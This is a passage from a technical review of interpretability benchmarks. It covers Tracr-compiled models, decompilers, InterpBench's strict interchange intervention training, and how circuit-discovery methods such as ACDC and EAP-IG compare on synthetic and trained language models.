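| Task | Handled longer inputs | Decompiled | Different circuits | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated token | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
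| Three interleaved majority votes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Models with short programs usually handle longer inputs, but not always. The last two columns show that a correct program doesn't determine which components carry it out, which affects what counts as ground truth. Ten models that find the most frequent token all ran the same program, but used seven different circuits between them. Among models that copy strings without repeated pairs, even the programs differed.

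Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple RASP program could describe a whole language model, because the model's training data is so varied. Language models may still contain small programs for particular tasks. For example, they contain induction heads, a two-step copying mechanism.

### Decompilers trained on compiled weights

Thurnherr and Riesen generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them with Tracr, and trained a neural network to decompile them by predicting each program from its weights. On 1,000 new programs, 26% of the predictions were identical to the original, and 73%, including the identical ones, produced the same outputs.

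The test programs came from the same generator as the training programs, and every set of weights came from Tracr. The 73% therefore measures how well the network inverts the compiler. Thurnherr and Riesen say the difference between compiled and trained weights is a barrier to practical use. Another barrier is size, since the decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it decompiles. Huang and colleagues' method needs no compiled examples, because it works directly on the trained model's computations.

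*Inverse Tracr* gives some idea of how much harder it is to recover a program from less tidy weights. Baker trained decompilers on compiled models, on compressed ones, and on models whose weights were all learned from a random start by imitating a compiled model layer by layer. The decompilers correctly predicted 73% of program tokens for compiled models, 66% for compressed ones and 60% for fully trained ones. The weights may not explain the whole decline, because Baker had far fewer examples of the compressed and fully trained models. Even for compiled models, the decompilers recovered the whole program only 0.4% of the time.

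Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, avoid decompiling ordinary weights. They train a modified transformer that is interpretable by design.

### The minimum-bar argument

Lindner and colleagues recommend treating a test on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". The premises are that compiled models are easier to interpret than trained ones and that a method that fails on an easy case will also fail on a hard one. If both hold, failure on a compiled model is strong evidence against a method, but success is only weak evidence for it.

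The residual stream of a compiled model is easier for a person to read than that of a trained one. Compiled models are small, their features lie on separate axes, and they fit the way researchers already think about transformers. But Lindner and colleagues warn that a method may succeed only because of this layout. For example, a method that treats every dimension as one feature would find `is_x` in the compiled `frac_prevs` model. It would fail if researchers rotated the residual stream, even though the model's computation would stay the same. Running a method before and after a rotation would expose this particular shortcut. The warning limits what a success on a compiled model can show, but failures should still be taken seriously.

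The second premise is more doubtful. Lindner and colleagues concede that some methods might rely on features that trained models have and compiled ones lack. Gradient-based methods could be an example. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that compiled models use only hard attention, which puts practically all the weight on the selected tokens. When a head gives one token a weight w, a small change in that token's score changes the weight in proportion to w(1 − w). This factor is 0.16 for a trained head with a weight of 0.8, but about 2 × 10⁻²² for a compiled head that selects a single token. A gradient-based method could therefore assign the score almost no importance, although the score determines what the head reads. The same method might work well on trained heads with softer attention.

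A method can also appear to fail because the ground truth it is scored against is wrong, as happened with ACDC in 2023. A low score on a compiled model is therefore a reason to look for the cause, and it counts against the method only if that cause would also be present in trained models.

The argument also applies only when compiled models are used to rule methods out. Researchers who adjust a method until it scores well on a benchmark assume that the benchmark resembles the models they care about. *InterpBench* (2024) raises this objection to Tracr, arguing that Tracr's models are too unrealistic for tuning the built-in assumptions of circuit-discovery algorithms.

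According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the features and algorithms that researchers identify in Tracr models may not generalise to trained transformers. Tracr's sorting program, for example, differs from the trained one.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists compiled models as one way to build benchmarks with known explanations, but it is concerned that small models influence which methods researchers develop. Researchers who study only toy models, or only narrow tasks in larger models, may favor methods that fail in settings that matter more for safety. The concern also applies to small models trained by gradient descent, since the review's main example is a small trained transformer that does modular addition. The review's most demanding test for an interpretability method is a fair comparison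 with other approaches on real-world tasks that researchers have not chosen to suit the method.

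## InterpBench: known circuits in trained weights

Compiled models have known circuits but unrealistic weights, and trained models have the opposite problem. Rohan Gupta and colleagues built *InterpBench* to combine a known circuit with weights learned by gradient descent. They took most of the circuits from Tracr models and trained new transformers under a loss that forces each one to follow its circuit.

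### Interchange intervention training

The method extends interchange intervention training (IIT), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. IIT uses a high-level model, which defines the circuit, and a low-level model, the transformer to be trained. In InterpBench, the high-level model is usually compiled. Before training, researchers assign each component of the circuit to a part of the low-level model.

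Each training step uses two inputs, a base and a source. Both models run on the base input with one circuit component set to the value it has on the source input. This is resample ablation of a single component, also called an interchange intervention. Gradient descent then adjusts the transformer to bring its output closer to the high-level model's.

IIT never intervenes on the parts of the transformer that don't correspond to anything in the circuit. Suppose the circuit computes 3x + 2 in one component, and the transformer adds the outputs of three components, A, B and C, of which only A corresponds to the circuit. Training could produce A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x. For x = 1 the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is correct. Setting A to its value for x = 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the circuit requires, so the IIT loss is zero. But setting B to its value for x = 4 gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. B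 affects the output even though it is supposed to be outside the circuit, so a discovery method that correctly reported B would be scored as wrong.

### The strictness loss

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) closes this gap with an additional loss. Let b be the base input, s the source input and y the correct output for b. H is the high-level model and L the transformer. V is a component of the circuit, V′ the matching part of the transformer, and U a component of the transformer outside the circuit. Writing L(b; U←s) for the output on b when U has its value from s, the three losses are:

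- intervention: loss(H(b; V←s), L(b; V′←s))
- strictness: loss(y, L(b; U←s))
- behaviour: loss(y, L(b))

The intervention loss is the one from IIT. The behaviour loss keeps the transformer accurate when nothing is replaced. The strictness loss penalises incorrect outputs when a component outside the circuit is replaced. In the example, replacing B gave 8 instead of 5, a squared error of 9, so training would push the transformer away from that solution.

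Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until every intervention on the validation data gave the required output. Under the strictness loss, however, a component outside the circuit can still add a constant to the output, because replacing a constant with itself changes nothing. The original version of the loss also replaces only one outside component at a time, so it can miss components that back each other up. To discourage such backups in 69 later models, the researchers replaced an average of half the outside components, chosen at random, in the same run.

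### The 86 models

InterpBench contains 85 models based on RASP programs and one based on a circuit from a language model. The InterpBench team obtained 26 of the programs by prompting GPT-4 with examples. The other 59 come from the dataset in *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024), which contains 121 programs, most of them short, and their compiled models.

Thurnherr and Scheurer had hoped language models would write the programs. An early version of GPT-4 got 49 of the 121 right, and they wrote the rest by hand. With 20 of the programs as examples in its prompt and five attempts at each task, GPT-4-turbo later solved 57 of the other 101 tasks. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the dataset for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, because compiled weights are so unlike trained ones.

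For InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues gave the transformers up to four attention heads per layer, whereas compiled models usually have one or two. They assigned each of the circuit's heads to a random head in the same layer. This leaves some heads outside the circuit, which a discovery method should reject.

The remaining model performs indirect object identification (IOI), the name-completion task whose GPT-2 circuit Miller and colleagues re-examined. It uses a simplified version of that circuit, in which one head locates a repeated name, a second looks up that name, and a third makes every other name more likely.

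The benchmark is less varied than its size suggests. Many TracrBench programs apply one function, such as doubling or cubing, to every element of a list, and differ only in the function. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) examined 84 of the models and removed 48 because their circuits duplicated those of eight others. They also found that one released model was defective.

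### How realistic the models are

Gupta and colleagues compared the semi-synthetic models with compiled models and with transformers trained normally on the same tasks. For `frac_prevs`, they used the KL divergence to measure how far the distribution of weights differed from that of the normally trained model.

InterpBench also tested whether the models responded to circuit discovery as ordinary models do. It ran ACDC on each model at a range of thresholds, mean-ablated the components ACDC rejected, and recorded the remaining accuracy. It then calculated how closely these accuracies correlated with those of the ordinary models, averaged over five tasks.

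| Model | Divergence from trained weights | Correlation with trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT alone | 0.12 | 0.86 |

SIIT models are much closer to trained models than Tracr models are on both measures. IIT alone scores slightly better, but it does not guarantee that the transformer uses only the intended circuit. Gupta and colleagues consider the difference between the two methods too small to support a strong conclusion.

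The weight comparison is weak evidence of realism because it doesn't depend on where each weight is in its matrix. Shuffling a matrix's entries would destroy the computation without changing the score. The correlation is more relevant to a benchmark for circuit discovery, but it covers only one discovery method.

Neither measure shows that ordinary training would produce the same algorithm, because SIIT imposes the RASP program's algorithm. The models also inherit Tracr's lack of layer norm. Each performs a single task, and Gupta and colleagues say this leaves too few features for superposition to appear.

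### Whether the transformer follows its circuit

To check the circuits, Gupta and colleagues resampled one component at a time and counted how often the output changed. In 12 of the 16 main models, components outside the circuit had practically no effect. In the other four, resampling an outside component changed the output at most 9% of the time. In models trained with IIT alone, some outside components had much larger effects.

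Circuits found by hand in language models are less clearly separated from the rest of the network. In GPT-2, resampling a component of the published IOI circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it. Some components outside the circuit changed the answer more often than some inside it. The researchers who found the circuit had not studied one of the MLPs, so these figures exclude it, although resampling it changed the answer almost every time.

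The semi-synthetic models do less well under zero ablation. In 8 of the 16, zeroing at least one component outside the circuit changed some outputs. In the model for the bracket-checking subroutine, zeroing one such component changed every output. In a model that detects spam by keyword, zeroing any component inside the circuit had no effect, while zeroing one outside it changed 10% of the outputs.

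The constants that the strictness loss allows could explain much of this. Zero ablation removes them, as it removed the positions in tracr-xproportion. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

The result of ablating everything outside the circuit together is harder to dismiss. With mean ablation, the `frac_prevs` model's accuracy fell to 0 when an answer had to be within 0.05 of the correct value. It was 28.9% at a tolerance of 0.1, 84.1% at 0.25 and 98.9% at 0.5. The larger tolerances are too generous for this task because the correct answers are fractions between 0 and 1. A tolerance of 0.25 accepts 1/3 in place of 1/2, and at a tolerance of 0.5, a model that always answered 1/2 would score 100%.

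The 14 classification models did better, keeping 63% to 100% of their answers correct, but only two kept all of them. Mean-ablating the same components one at a time had almost no effect. This is probably because the strictness loss used to train these models replaced only one outside component at a time. Ablating many components together can also push a network into states it does not normally enter, which Gupta and colleagues say would happen in realistic models too.

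The ground truth is therefore reliable for resampling one component, the intervention used in training, but less reliable for other interventions. It is also coarser than in a compiled model. SIIT constrains whole attention heads, so a head may implement its function through its queries and keys, its values, or both. Gupta and colleagues merge the query, key and value inputs before scoring a discovery method.

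### Attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a faster method that estimates the effect of all the edges together. It runs the model on the original and corrupted inputs and uses gradients to predict how much the output error would change if an edge carried its corrupted value:

score = (corrupted activation − original activation) · gradient of the error.

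The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant between the original value and the corrupted one, so it can be badly wrong where the output has levelled off. Suppose the output is 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰ᵃ), and corruption changes a from 1 to −1. The output drops from almost 1 to almost 0, but the slope at a = 1 is only about 0.00045, so the predicted change is about −0.0009.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. In the example, averaging over ten evenly spaced values of *a* gives a predicted change of −0.998, close to the true change. EAP-IG takes more compute than EAP because it computes a gradient at each point.

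### The ranking on 16 models

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods by their AUC for edges, using ACDC as the reference. The last column shows the probability that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's score on a randomly chosen model, with ties counted as half.

| Compared with ACDC | p-value | Probability that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork Probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
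| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP-IG | 0.10 | 0.56 |

On InterpBench, ACDC clearly beat EAP and the node version of Subnetwork Probing. Tests on the two compiled models from 2023 showed no clear difference between ACDC and Subnetwork Probing once the models' labels were corrected.

The other two comparisons are less clear. *InterpBench* describes ACDC as substantially better than the edge version of Subnetwork Probing, and describes EAP-IG as equally good as ACDC. But ACDC's advantage over each was small and about the same size, and only one of the two differences was statistically significant. Finding no significant difference across 16 models does not establish that two methods are equally good.

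### Whether failure on InterpBench predicts failure elsewhere

Gupta and colleagues concede that their models are small and may not represent large ones. They still call the benchmark a "worst-case analysis", arguing that if a method cannot find accurate circuits here, it will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. This is the minimum-bar argument applied to semi-synthetic models, and whether it holds again depends on why the method failed.

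Their own inspection suggests a cause that may be specific to the benchmark. The gradients in SIIT models were very small, possibly because the team had trained the models until they passed every intervention test. This could explain the low scores of EAP and Subnetwork Probing, which both rely on gradients. But small gradients alone would not lower the scores, because AUC depends only on how a method orders the edges, and shrinking every gradient equally would leave that order unchanged. The gradients would have to be small for some important edges but not for others, as in the example of the flat curve. That would also fit the much better results of EAP-IG.

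Results on language models count against the claim. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared circuit-discovery methods on four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. Attribution methods, the family that includes EAP, and methods that learn a mask, the family that includes Subnetwork Probing, did best.

The MIB team scored the language models by behaviour, since their true circuits are unknown. For a circuit C in a network N, they calculated

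faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m measures the preference for the correct answer over the answer to the corrupted input, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit shows the same preference as the full model. They measured it at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and took the area under the resulting curve as the method's score.

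For a fifth model, Mueller and colleagues followed InterpBench's approach and trained a transformer with a known IOI circuit, so they could calculate an AUC for edges. Most of MIB measures whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, and they use only this model to test whether a method finds the right edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition built on the benchmark.

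### A second ranking, and 22 rejected models

EAP's poor result did not recur when Tan and colleagues ran the same five methods again. They used 15 InterpBench models and one that they had trained themselves. They calculated both an AUC for edges and MIB's behaviour score:

| Method | Median AUC for edges | Mean behaviour score |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.956 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.831 |
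| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.952 |
| Subnetwork Probing, nodes | 0.848 | 0.861 |

EAP's AUC was close to ACDC's and well above that of both versions of Subnetwork Probing. The mix of models was different, and Tan and colleagues used validation data to choose how to turn each method's scores into circuits. Either change could have helped EAP. Its failure in 2024 therefore seems to depend on the details of the test, so that failure is a poor basis for predictions about larger models.

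The methods also rank differently in the two columns. The edge version of Subnetwork Probing preserved behaviour almost as well as ACDC but was much worse at finding the known edges, so a set of edges can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the circuit that training put there.

A method can have an AUC near 1 and still make many errors. The median circuit contained 5.7% of the model's edges, so a method that wrongly kept 5% of the other edges would return almost as many wrong edges as right ones. When Tan and colleagues limited each method to as many edges as the true circuit had, ACDC found a median of 56% of the correct edges, EAP-IG 58% and EAP 59%.

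They mainly wanted to train a neural network on known circuits so that it could predict the circuits of new models, which required more examples. They applied SIIT to 30 further TracrBench programs but could use only 8 of the resulting models. One program did not compile within the time limit. For 21 others, the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs. SIIT therefore does not reliably produce a working model from an arbitrary RASP program. If the programs that fail tend to be harder, the benchmark will over-represent easy circuits.

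### ACDC and EAP-IG on language models

ACDC and EAP-IG performed similarly in both comparisons on InterpBench, but not on the language models tested in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on copying a token from an earlier sequence: after "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict D. They resampled every edge outside a circuit and measured how much of the full model's accuracy remained. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of that accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits, with the same number of edges, kept 2–15%.

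This test differs from InterpBench in its models, its task and its measure of success. The models learned from ordinary text and have no known circuit, so the score measures whether a circuit works rather than whether its edges are correct. The comparison also uses only the circuit size that ACDC produced, while AUC covers the whole range of sizes. In the larger models, EAP-IG needed three to five times as many edges to reach half the full model's accuracy.

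Scoring behaviour instead of correct edges cannot explain the gap by itself, because EAP-IG nearly matched ACDC on both scores in Tan and colleagues' test. The fixed size may be part of the reason. Bayat Makou and colleagues also point out that EAP-IG scores edges separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones, but those edges may not connect into a working circuit.

Redundancy could make this problem worse in language models. If two routes carry the same information, ACDC can delete one and will then detect that the other has become essential. EAP-IG scores edges with both routes intact, so it may select a few edges from each without including all of either route. SIIT penalises components outside the circuit that affect the output, which removes many of these alternative routes. InterpBench may therefore fail to test this difference between the two methods, which matters in ordinary language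 models.

Redundancy also makes it doubtful that a language model has one correct circuit for a task. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for the copying task, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits contained different edges, but edges found only with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs with tokens from the same group produced different circuits that worked equally well.
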